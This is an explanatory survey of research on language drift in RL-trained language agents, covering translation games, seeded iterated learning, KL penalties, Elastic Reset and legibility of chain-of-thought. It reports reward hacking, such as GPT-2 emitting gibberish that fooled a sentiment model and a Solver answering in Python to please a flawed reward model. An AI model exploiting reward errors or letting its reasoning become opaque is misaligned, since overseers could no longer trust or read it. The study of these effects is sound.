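Jacob and colleagues propose sharing one executor among several instructors with different tasks. Suppose we add a second game, in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red, and give it its own instructor. If both instructors start with the same habits, any habit that leads to the executor being rewarded for reversing the words in one game leads to it being penalized equally for doing so in the other. These effects cancel, so the executor's initial understanding determines the outcome. If v starts above ½, the executor ends up following English however badly the instructors begin. The proof applies only to agents this simple and to tasks that are exact opposites.

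To test the idea on larger networks, they used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor chooses orders and an executor controls an army. The instructor could choose only from 500 common orders written by people, so the orders could drift in meaning but not in grammar. Both networks first imitated human players and then trained on wins and losses alone. Some executors trained under one set of rules, and others trained under three sets, with a separate instructor for each set.

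Under the original rules, the executor trained on three sets of rules won 76.5 per cent of its games with its own instructor, and the one trained on a single set won 65.7 per cent. When the researchers paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people, the figures fell to 60.7 and 48.4 per cent. The gap between the executors grew only from 10.8 to 12.3 points, which is weak evidence that training on more sets reduced drift. The results after three times as much training are more convincing, because the gap was 3.7 points with the executors' own instructors and 8.0 points with the instructor that had only imitated people.

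Jacob and colleagues also checked which unit the executor built when an order named one. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over unit types, came to 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen, so an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" did better than expected, and the researchers think this advantage shifted the word's meaning. But the reward favoured the stronger unit rather than the obscure usage, since an instructor that asked for spearmen in plain English would have gained the same advantage.

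Having several partners may help in a similar way. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, argue that people keep to a common language because they have to talk to many others, whereas twins sometimes develop a private one. In their game, a questioner asks an answerer ten questions about an image that only the answerer can see, and both earn a reward as the questioner's estimate of the image improves. The agents first learned from human conversations. When a single pair then trained together for reward, its language became incoherent. One exchange the researchers quote begins with the question "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answer "you couldn't be late teens, his".

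Sixty-one people ranked conversations from four systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). For the grammar of the answers, the average rank was 3.75 for the single questioner-answerer pair, 2.20 for agents that had only imitated people, 1.98 for one answerer trained with three questioners, and 2.05 for three answerers trained with one questioner. The versions with several partners did about as well at the game as the single pair, so the pair's strange language seems to have helped it little, which fits the weak claim better than the strong one.

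The comparison may be flawed because when three agents share a role, each receives only about a third of the updates and has less opportunity to drift. But the answerer that worked with three questioners received every update and still kept its grammar. The variety of its partners may have helped, or it may have been enough that each partner changed more slowly, making them more like Facebook's frozen partner. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

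A reasoning model reads its own reasoning, so it has neither a frozen partner nor a community. But it trains on many kinds of problems, so a new sense of "divide" that was harmless in one kind could cause mistakes in another. The reward would then discourage that sense.

### Self-play with a modern language model

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The same model writes a task as the Challenger and several answers as the Solver, and a separate reward model scores the answers. High scores reward the Solver and penalize the Challenger, so the Challenger learns to write tasks that the Solver handles badly.

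The Challenger could easily defeat the Solver by sending it gibberish. Kuba and colleagues say that their KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, prevents this.

This penalty was not always enough. In some experiments the game eventually degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver often learned to answer most queries in Python code, even when code was clearly no help. The flawed reward model scored such answers highly, so chance drift does not explain the pattern.

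To fix this, the researchers added a reward for quality. The original model, which does not change during training, gives each exchange up to seven points, including one for a clear task and one for an answer the user can understand. Both roles receive these points, so the Challenger no longer gains by making the exchange worthless. The team found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

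The quality reward made a modest difference in the final tests, which used a more reliable reward model. Kuba and colleagues started from a version of Llama already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It beat the original model in 40.9 per cent of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties allowed. Self-play raised this win rate to 43.1 per cent with the quality reward and lowered it to 40.0 per cent without it. The win rates measure the judge's preferences, and legibility is at most one part of those.

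The unchanged copy of Llama plays much the same role as the frozen partner in Facebook's experiment, because it is a reader that cannot learn new conventions. But it also directly rewards the model for being clear, so the stable runs do not show whether the language would have stayed readable if only results had been rewarded.

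## A translation game that measures how far English drifts

The drift in the Facebook negotiators' English would have been hard to measure because a negotiation, unlike a translation, has no correct wording to compare it with. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game in which two agents translate from one language to another through English, and compared that English with human translations as training went on.

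### French to German by way of English

The first agent reads a French sentence and writes an English one. The second agent reads the English, without seeing the French, and writes German. Only the German affects the reward. The sentences are captions from a collection of 30,000 photographs, and each caption has a human version in all three languages. The agents trained only on the French and German captions, and Lee and colleagues kept the English ones to measure how far the agents' English drifted.

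Both agents could already translate, having learned from transcripts of TED talks. During the game, the second agent learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received. The first learned by policy gradient, with the reward

R = log p_B(German | English)

where p_B is the probability that the second agent gives to the correct German after reading the first agent's message. A garbled message earns as much as a well-written one if the second agent can work out the same German from it. The English is in much the same position as a chain of thought.

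The messages soon became very long. The first agent gained nothing by ending a sentence, so it kept repeating the same word, and Lee and colleagues had to limit each message to the length of the French original. A private language can be wordier than ordinary English when nothing penalizes length.

To score the translations, they used BLEU, a standard automatic measure that runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one:

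BLEU = 100 × s × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also appear in the human version, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. The factor s lowers the score of translations that are too short. Suppose the human caption is "a child is sitting on a rock" and the agent writes "a punk is sitting on a rock". Six of its seven words match, as do four of its six two-word sequences, three of its five three-word sequences and two of its four four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU of 64. (In practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set.) "A toddler is sitting on a rock" would also score 64, although it wouldn't mislead a reader. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one wording, so it is only a rough guide to legibility, and even good translations usually score far below 100.

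### Fifteen points of English

Before the game, the first agent's English scored 27.18 and the chain's final German scored 16.30. After training on the German reward alone, the German scored 24.51 and the English scored 12.38.

One caption describes an old man in a black jacket. The first agent described him as "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then wrote "table" five more times. The second agent turned this into good German about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. The message didn't contain the word "man", but "teaching" seems to have conveyed that meaning.

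One of the trained agents used "punk" to mean "child". It wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English had "child". No training text connected the two words, so the agents must have learned this meaning during the game. This is the kind of semantic drift that Jacob and colleagues analysed.

The drift affected small grammatical words most. In a test on TED talks, the first agent used the word "to" in only 22 per cent of the cases where the human translation did. Lee and colleagues suggest that the second agent relied more on nouns and verbs, so the first could neglect other words. The drifted English was also repetitive. On the captions, its overall vocabulary was slightly larger than before the game, but an average message contained 9 different words instead of 12.

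When Lee and colleagues froze the first agent, so that its English stayed the same, and trained only the second, the German score still rose to 22.37. About three-quarters of the German gain therefore came from the second agent getting better at translating the same English.

### A reward for form and a reward for meaning

Lee and colleagues then tried two anchors. The first is a language model that had learned from human text and did not change during the game. It adds to the reward whenever the message is probable English:

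R = log p_B(German | English) + β_LM × log p_LM(English)

The number β_LM sets the strength of the anchor. This reward depends only on the form of the English. Lee and colleagues point out that "democracy is a political system" is good English whatever the French sentence was about.

The second anchor concerns meaning. Each caption belongs to a photograph, and a separate model, trained to match photographs with captions, scores how well the message fits the right one:

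R = log p_B(German | English) + β_G × log p_G(photograph | English)

If the first agent calls a child a punk, its words match the photograph of the child less well and the reward falls. The agent can also receive both extra rewards at once. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over three training runs, with separate results for language models trained on Wikipedia and on other photograph captions.

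| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First agent frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| German reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With photographs | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With language model (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both (Wikipedia) | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With language model (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With both (captions) | 26.24 | 27.86 |

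The photographs alone did little to prevent drift, presumably because an agent can name the right objects in terrible English. The language model alone helped much more, but agents trained with it overused common words and scattered quotation marks through their captions. Their English could also be fluent but leave out details. For example, it omitted the colour of the old man's jacket, so the German did too. With both anchors, the agent wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". Lee and colleagues found a few swapped words like "punk" in agents with the language model alone, but none in agents with both anchors.

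### Did the drift earn anything?

All nine anchored versions that Lee and colleagues tested had higher German scores than the unanchored one, by between 1.7 and 3.6 points, and the agents that wrote better English were also better at the task. If the agents had abandoned English because something else worked better, holding them to English should have lowered their scores. The result is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, at least as a claim about which language earns the most reward.

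However, the anchors supplied information as well as constraining the English. A language model trained on captions captures how captions are usually worded, and a photograph contains facts about the scene. Some of the gain in the German score may have come from this information. It can't explain the whole gain, because Wikipedia contains little that resembles a photograph caption, and the model trained on it still raised the score by 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues also tuned the strength of the anchors to get the highest German score, which gave the anchored agents more chances to do well.

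They explain this as a search problem. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, an agent can write about 10⁴³ different ten-token messages, and its only feedback for finding good ones is a single number. The anchors confine the search to messages that resemble English and fit the scene, which the second agent already reads fairly well. On this account, the drift was a learning failure. The first agent moved away from English because its feedback was poor, and the second agent made the changes permanent by constantly adapting to the latest messages.

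Reward may still have moved the agents away from good English one step at a time. A policy gradient improves on what the agent already does, and for an agent that has no reliable word for a child, "punk" is an improvement. Each such step can increase reward even if the resulting language gets less reward than good English would have. The experiment is therefore evidence that opaque English is not the best solution, but it can't show that every step towards it had no effect on reward.

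### Seeded iterated learning

Lee and colleagues' anchors need a good language model, and photographs for the meaning of words. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) looked for a method that needs neither, drawing on research into how human languages evolve. In Simon Kirby's models of iterated learning, each generation learns the language from a limited number of examples that the previous generation produced. Regular patterns survive because a learner can infer them from a few examples, while irregular ones tend to get lost.

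Lu and colleagues' version works in rounds.

1. A pair of agents that has learned from human text becomes the first "student" pair.
2. A copy of the student pair, the "teacher" pair, trains on the game for a fixed number of updates with no anchor. Its language begins to drift.
3. The teacher's first agent writes its most probable message for many inputs, and the student's first agent learns to imitate these messages for a short time.
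4. The student's second agent practises reading the new messages while the first stays frozen.
5. The updated student pair starts the next round.

In the translation game, the teacher trained for 4,000 updates and the student imitated it for only 200. The short imitation phase is supposed to let the student learn what recurs across many messages, such as better vocabulary for captions, while leaving it little time to memorise oddities. To check this, Lu and colleagues used a separate language model to measure how probable each teacher's and student's English was. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable than the teacher's.

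Kirby's learners begin from nothing, and earlier mathematical work showed that a chain of such learners eventually forgets the language it started with. Lu and colleagues therefore began each round with the previous student, which is why the method is called "seeded". They also tried returning to the original model each round, but the task score soon stopped improving.

Lu and colleagues first tested the method on a Lewis game, a signalling game named after the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees an object with five properties, each with five possible values, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible objects. The sender describes the object in five words, drawn from a vocabulary of 25 that has one word for each value of each property, and a receiver tries to reconstruct the object. Because the correct language is known, they could measure the share of words that were right and the share of properties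 that the receiver recovered.

Before the game, both figures were about 65 per cent. Training on the task alone raised both, but the receiver recovered more properties than the sender named correctly, so it must have learned what some of the sender's wrong words meant. In one case the sender at first clearly preferred the right word, number 22, but gradually replaced it with number 21. Seeded iterated learning did much better on both measures.

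The agents had learned the correct language from only ten objects. Lu and colleagues explain that with more, the agents solved the game in that language, which left no drift to study. This agrees with Jacob and colleagues' theorem about weakly learned words. It also suggests that results from these games exaggerate the danger of drift for a model that has read a large part of the internet.

In the translation game, Lu and colleagues trained the first agent with straight-through Gumbel-softmax instead of a policy gradient. This technique passes the second agent's error back through the chosen words as if they were continuous quantities. The feedback shows which changes would have helped, so it is less noisy than a single reward. The English score still fell from 29.39 to 14.50, while the German score rose from 15.68 to 27.11. With seeded iterated learning, the English score stayed at 29.40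 and the German score reached 28.29, the best of any method they tried.

Much of the collapse in the English score came from padding. The unanchored agent often ended a caption with a row of full stops, and when Lu and colleagues limited the length of its messages, the score fell only to 23.41. The remaining damage was mostly to the form of the English. A separate model used the English alone to pick the right photograph out of twenty. It succeeded 21.9 per cent of the time before the game, 18.9 per cent after training with the limit and 9.7 per cent after training without it. But the shorter messages were still almost as improbable as the long ones according to the language model.

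Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English captions, which makes this one of the few drift experiments with human readers. Without seeing the French, they preferred the original agent's English to the unanchored agent's 84 per cent of the time. Readers who saw the French slightly preferred the captions from seeded iterated learning to the original agent's, and those who did not slightly preferred the original agent's, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

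The method has to keep running to stop the English from getting worse. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 updates and continued with ordinary training, the English began to decline at once while the German kept improving. The method also had trouble with rare words. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, it produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". The original agent's version, "a man named after a rock man", was already poor, so the method had little good English to preserve.

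### Mixing human text into the game

A simpler remedy is to keep training on human text throughout, as the Facebook team did with its negotiator. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, call all such methods supervised self-play, or S2P. In the version that Lu and colleagues used, each update reduces the sum

L = L_game + α × L_human

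where L_game measures failure at the task, L_human measures how badly the agent predicts human text, and α sets the balance.

Lowe and colleagues wanted agents to learn to understand people from as little human data as possible, and they compared different orders of training on human data and self-play. Using all the human data first worked best. Agents that invented their own code and then learned the human language did worse. In a small test with ten words, agents that already knew some of the words from human data made sensible guesses about others during self-play. When self-play came first, the human data corrected only the words it covered.

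They also trained 50 agents on the same 10,000 human captions from different random starting weights. The agents often disagreed about which picture a caption described, and they did slightly better with their own partners than with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with both human data and reward could still develop many private habits, and which ones each pair acquired seems to have depended on chance.

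Lu and colleagues tested three values of α in the translation game.

| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| First agent frozen | 29.39 | 22.02 |
| Task alone | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| S2P, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 |
| S2P, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| S2P, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

With α at 1, the agents kept all the English they had started with and did slightly better at German than the agents that had lost half of theirs. The anchor substantially reduced German scores only when α was 5, where they fell by 2.7 points while English rose by one. The human text in this experiment came from TED talks, so a strong anchor also pulled the agents away from the language of captions.

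That result came from a limited amount of training. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for 200,000 updates. After about 150,000, the English of the S2P agents suddenly collapsed. This happened repeatedly. A larger α delayed the collapse and sometimes prevented it, but it also lowered the German score.

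To find out why, Lu and colleagues compared the direction in which the game pushed the first agent's weights with the direction in which the human text pushed them. For most of the training, the two directions were roughly at right angles, so neither undid the other's effect. They began to oppose each other at the point where the English collapsed. The researchers suspect that the mismatch between TED talks and captions was the cause, though they say the exact mechanism is unclear. An anchor can evidently hold for a long time and then fail, so a short experiment may not show whether it will hold in a long run.

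Seeded iterated learning did not collapse in this way, but its agents developed their own style of English. Although they wrote fluently, they gave a low probability to translations written by people. The follow-up therefore combines the two methods as supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL). The teacher trains on the game and on human text together, and the student then imitates the teacher as before.

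Lu and colleagues report that SSIL matched the German scores of both older methods, ended with the best English and avoided the late collapse, but predicted human translations less well than S2P. When they added human text to the student's lessons instead of the teacher's, the results depended heavily on the proportions, and even the best were no better than SSIL's.

### How much drift was there?

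Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues repeated the translation game in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (2022) and found much less drift. With the German reward alone, their first agent's English score fell 2.6 points, from 32.6 to 30.0, compared with a fall of 14.8 points in Lee and colleagues' study. The German score rose from 18.0 to 30.3, a larger gain than in either earlier study. They concluded that previous researchers had overstated the problem.

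Their agents used the same kind of recurrent network, with better initial training and a few technical differences, including how the baseline was calculated. But the researchers attribute most of the discrepancy to the length of training. They argue that in the earlier experiments the German score had levelled off while the English score kept falling, so the additional updates produced only drift. If they are right, this is close to a direct observation of drift without reward.

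This is probably only part of the answer. Lee and colleagues used the German score to decide when to stop training, and Lu and colleagues reported the English at the point where the German was best, so neither group measured the English after an arbitrary amount of training. But when the German score is nearly flat, its highest point can come late by chance, after the English has deteriorated a good deal.

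Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested the second agent separately by giving it human English to translate. After the game, it translated this English better than a second agent that had trained with a frozen partner. It had learned to read the drifted English without forgetting ordinary English, so the first agent could presumably have gone back to ordinary English with little loss in performance.

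They could not reproduce the success of seeded iterated learning, even after working with its inventors for months. In their experiments, the method lost 4.9 points of English and gained only 6.3 of German. The central step failed because the student never became better than the teacher it imitated. They suspect that differences in the initial training caused this. A method that depends on such details is hard to recommend as a safeguard.

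### Elastic Reset

The same group then proposed an anchor that adds nothing to the reward. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues keep three sets of weights: the original model θ₀, the model in training θ, and a running average θ̄. After every update the average moves slightly towards the current model,

θ̄ ← 0.99 × θ̄ + 0.01 × θ

and at long intervals the method makes two replacements. The running average becomes the current model, and the original model becomes the new running average. Training then continues, with the first replacement undoing some of the drift and the second preventing the average from drifting away over several rounds.

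For the translation game they used small transformers, trained for 50,000 updates and reset twice. They also added a very light KL penalty.

| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 36.2 | 23.8 |
| First agent frozen | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Task alone | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| S2P | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

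With a better-trained baseline, anchored agents no longer have the advantage that Lee and colleagues found. The unanchored agent has the highest German score in the table, a gain of 9.4 points, but its English fell by 6.7 points. Elastic Reset gained 9.1 points of German, and its English stayed as good as before the game. Drift hurt the agents' performance in Lee and colleagues' study but not in this one, and it helped little, if at all, in either.

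In every version that trained the first agent, its English improved before it declined. The agent had first been trained on TED talks, so the early improvement probably came from adapting to captions. While the agent still had something useful to learn, its English and its reward improved together.

Noukhovitch and colleagues call drift "a problem of noisy optimization". They support this with an experiment in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned to complete film reviews in a positive tone. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network to estimate, at each word, the reward a text will earn, which gives more precise feedback than one score for the whole text. When the researchers froze this second network so that its estimates stayed poor, GPT-2 reached the same reward but drifted further, which shows that drift can depend on the quality of the feedback even when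 the reward is equal. The reward was based on the text itself, so the experiment does not carry over directly to a message or a chain of thought that nobody scores.

The resets also suggest that much of the damage may have been short-lived noise in the weights, which averaging removes. With a factor of 0.99, the running average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. Yet after 23,000 updates, replacing the current model with this average brought back much of the lost English. If the agent had slowly built a settled new code, the average would have contained that code too. However, Lu and colleagues' less noisy training method also produced severe drift, which counts against this explanation.

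Elastic Reset slows drift, but the agent starts to drift again after each reset. The second of the two resets came only 4,000 updates before the final measurement, which makes the result look better than it should. Noukhovitch and colleagues say the method is sensitive to how often it resets, and they chose the interval by watching for signs that the model was overfitting. Resetting fully to the original weights is cruder and worked less well, with an English score of 33.3 and a German score of 32.5.

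They also tried the method on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which they trained to answer technical questions using a reward model based on people's votes. Its perplexity on human answers rose from 4.43 to 4.57 with resets and to 4.62 without them, a small difference. Resets had a larger effect on its other abilities, as measured by a set of programming problems. The original model and the one trained with resets both solved 11.0 per cent at the first attempt, while the one trained without resets solved 7.8 per cent.

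All the agents in the translation game were tiny by current standards. Lee and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, with a single layer of 256 units. The transformers in the later study had six layers. The agents had learned English from a modest collection of talks, and their English was poor. As in the two-word example, much depends on how likely the odd word is at the start. A network trained on few captions about children may give "punk" a real chance, whereas a large model would almost never write it there.

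## Image-guessing agents and the penalty for leaving the original model

BLEU scores show that the translation agents moved away from human English, but not how much of their English a person could still understand. Lazaridou and colleagues tested human understanding directly by having people take the listener's place in their guessing game with pairs of cartoon scenes. They collected 400 human choices for each trained speaker. Random guessing would be right half the time.

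One anchor they tried was a penalty on the KL divergence between the speaker and its original version. This penalty later became a standard part of training language models on human feedback, but some developers dropped it when they began to train reasoning models.

### Four ways to train a speaker

Most of the speakers started as copies of a captioner, a small network trained on human captions to describe scenes. The captioner saw only the target scene, so it could not choose a description that ruled out the other scene.

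Lazaridou and colleagues trained the captioner on the listener's success alone, then again with a KL penalty. They also tried multi-task training, in which the captioner kept learning from human captions while it played. Their own proposal, reranking, left the captioner unchanged. The captioner produced 20 candidate captions, and a small extra network that saw both scenes learned from the reward which caption to send. In the most successful variant, the extra network estimated which scene a listener would pick after reading each caption.

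The table gives results for difficult pairs, in which the two scenes look alike. The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability that a separate language model gave to the messages. A value of −8.6 means roughly one in 5,000, and −442 means one in 10¹⁹².

| Speaker | Correct with its training partner | Correct with people | Log-probability of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged captioner | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
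| Reward alone | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Multi-task, captions weighted 0.1 | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Multi-task, captions weighted 1 | 90% | 69% | −10.7 |
| Reranking | 92% | 81% | −10.2 |
| Reranking with a model of the listener | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |
| Code invented from nothing | 98% | 50% | not given |

The speaker trained on reward alone, which wrote "it is camping camping", gained five points with its training partner but lost sixteen with people. Almost none of its three-word sequences appeared in the human captions of the same scene, compared with 30 per cent of the captioner's.

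The KL penalty repaired most of the grammar, but people still understood this speaker less well than the captioner it started from. One of its messages, "mike is sitting on the tent", is grammatical, but the researchers marked "on" as wrong. Multi-task training had a similar result. Only reranking improved people's understanding, and only the variant with a model of the listener beat the captioner by more than chance would explain. Training could not make its sentences ungrammatical, because the unchanged captioner wrote all of them.

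The invented code scored highest with its own partner, but this is limited evidence for the strong claim. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that this speaker did best because it had the fewest constraints. But it also saw both scenes, unlike the fine-tuned captioner, and chose from 100 symbols instead of 2,685 words, which makes good messages easier to find. On easy pairs, one of the reranking speakers matched the invented code's 99 per cent while using English, so any advantage of the invented code was small.

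The training on "reward alone" also included an entropy bonus in every experiment that used a policy gradient. This bonus rewards a model for being less predictable, which helps it explore. In the two-word example, it would steadily push "therefore" and "marrow" towards equal use. The bonus may have caused some of the damage to the speaker's English.

### True captions with private meanings

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. The example "Mike has a hat" comes from this experiment.

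As the two agents became freer to adapt to each other, the training partner's accuracy rose and people's accuracy with the same kind of captions fell. When only the network that chose the caption could learn, the partner was right 88 per cent of the time and people 92 per cent. When the speaker's image-recognition network could learn too, the figures were 92 and 90 per cent, and when both agents' image networks could learn, they were 96 and 88 per cent.

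A KL penalty is a poor defence against ordinary sentences acquiring private meanings, because it depends on how improbable the text is under the original model, and these sentences are not improbable. Suppose the original model considers five captions equally likely and the trained one always sends the same one. The divergence is log 5, or about 1.6 nats, the unit for KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this reduces the reward by 0.16. Raising success from 88 to 96 per cent exactly offsets that reduction, since right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1. Gibberish that the original model would almost never write can add hundreds of nats to the divergence.

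When Lazaridou and colleagues trained the speaker with the KL penalty and a fixed listener, people's success rose from 69 to 75 per cent, still below the captioner's 78.

### Equally rewarded messages keep their proportions

Although the penalty can miss changes of meaning, it should in theory be very good at preventing neutral drift in wording. Let π₀(m) be the probability that the original model gives to a message m, π(m) its probability after training, and R(m) its reward. Training with the penalty aims to maximise

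J = Σ π(m) R(m) − β Σ π(m) log[π(m) / π₀(m)]

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the original model. The number β sets the price of moving away. To find the best π, we define another distribution,

π\*(m) = π₀(m) × e^(R(m)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this for π₀ and substitute it into J, the rewards cancel and leave

J = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

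Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when π equals π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a belief update in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

For any two messages, the formula gives

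π\*(m₁) / π\*(m₂) = [π₀(m₁) / π₀(m₂)] × e^((R(m₁) − R(m₂))/β)

If they earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their proportions stay as they were, so "therefore" and "marrow" remain at nine to one however small β is. Without the penalty, any mixture of the two would be equally good. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy of right-or-wrong rewards, in which a model that always repeats one correct solution scores as well as one that keeps all the variety of the original.

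The penalty also reduces reward very little. If the original model solves half its problems, the optimum for β = 0.1 fails on one in 22,000. If it solves one in a thousand, the optimum succeeds 96 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero, success approaches 100 per cent and the successful outputs keep their original proportions. In this limit, training arrives at the original model with its failures filtered out, which is the distribution Shenfeld and colleagues used in their argument.

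If "marrow" instead raises the success rate by one percentage point, its share at the optimum is 11 per cent for β = 0.1, 23 per cent for β = 0.01 and more than 99.9 per cent for β = 0.001. A tiny penalty is enough to limit drift if the weak claim is right, but if the strong claim is right, the penalty has to be large compared with the reward gained from the shorthand, and limiting drift then limits reward as well.

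The derivation assumes that training can reach any distribution, but a neural network may not be able to. Dymetman illustrates the problem with a model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and is rewarded if the first and last match. The model's last digit can depend only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first directly, and the easiest way to make them match is to repeat one digit throughout. Nine sequences are correct, but with β at 0.2 the trained model gave 97 per cent of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, and with β at 0.1 it gave 97 per cent to 000 alone.

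Language models are far less limited, and Dymetman extends the result to them as a qualitative prediction. If it holds, a small β may let a model settle on whichever correct phrasing is easiest to produce reliably, which may not be the most readable. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such narrowing by training towards the filtered distribution with a different measure of distance. On a theorem-proving test, their method solved more of the problems at least once over repeated attempts than any earlier method.

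### A weak pull takes a long time

The optimum also leaves out the noise in training, which is what causes neutral drift in the first place. In the two-word example, the penalty moves t on average by

−η × β × p(1 − p) × (t − t₀)

per update, where t₀ is the starting value of 2.2. This pull gets stronger as t moves away, while chance keeps pushing t around with the variance worked out earlier. If we again treat p(1 − p) as constant, the two balance when the variance of t is

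η × E[(R − b)²] / (2β)

The factor p(1 − p) appears in both the pull and the noise, so it cancels. With a step size of 0.1 and (R − b)² equal to 0.25, the standard deviation is about 1.1 for β = 0.01 and 0.35 for β = 0.1. The probability of "therefore" typically stays between 0.75 and 0.96 with the weaker penalty, and between 0.86 and 0.93 with the stronger one.

The balance forms gradually, because the penalty takes about 1 / (η × β × p(1 − p)) updates to undo two-thirds of a displacement.

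| β | Updates to undo two-thirds of a displacement | Standard deviation of t after 10,000 updates | Long-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1.5 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 111,000 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With β at 0.001, the optimum is still nine to one, but over 10,000 updates the word wanders almost as far as it would with no penalty. A smaller step size would reduce the wandering, but it would also slow the penalty's pull toward the optimum. β therefore has to be small enough that the penalty barely reduces the reward, but large enough that it takes effect within the run. In this example, 0.1 meets both conditions.

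*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar pull in a mathematical model of training with an unreliable checker. Any positive penalty weight β keeps the trained model from settling entirely on wrong answers, but as β shrinks, the model can settle arbitrarily close to giving only wrong answers.

### From melodies to human feedback

The penalty came into language modelling from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on existing tunes to compose melodies note by note. Its melodies wandered, so they rewarded it for following rules of music theory. Those rules describe only part of what makes a good tune. To preserve the rest, they also penalised the network for diverging from a frozen copy of the original. They used the same method to generate molecules.

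Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. GPT-2 then trained on the score

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score for continuation y of passage x, and ρ is the original GPT-2.

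They also trained GPT-2 without the penalty, using an automatic score for positive sentiment as the reward. It continued three unrelated passages with the same words, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The sentiment model rated this kind of text 99.97 per cent positive. With an entropy bonus added, GPT-2 still produced gibberish, but with different phrases, such as "Love this ride instantly". The reward was computed from the text itself, and the sentiment model's errors meant that gibberish earned more than English, so training pushed GPT-2 towards gibberish rather than merely letting it drift there.

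Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep GPT-2's text within the range where the reward model was reliable. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent, since they had asked people to judge only style. They set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence from the original model, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. They did this partly because runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended with quite different divergences.

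The main justification for the penalty is still that reward models are unreliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty by warning that a model may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. Korbak, Perez and Buckley give a broader reason. A language model should produce a range of texts with sensible probabilities, and they argue that training on reward alone destroys this range even when the reward is perfect, because it moves all the probability to the best-scoring texts.

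The penalty may matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. At the same distance, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the imperfect reward but no better on the true goal. Stopping early also limits drift, but developers of reasoning models want to keep training as long as performance improves.

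### Reasoning models without the penalty

When a program checks the answers, there is no reward model to exploit, so the main reason for the penalty disappears. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty. Its stated reason is that a model learning long chains of thought "can diverge significantly from the initial model", so the restriction "is not necessary". The recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from near zero to 50 per cent.

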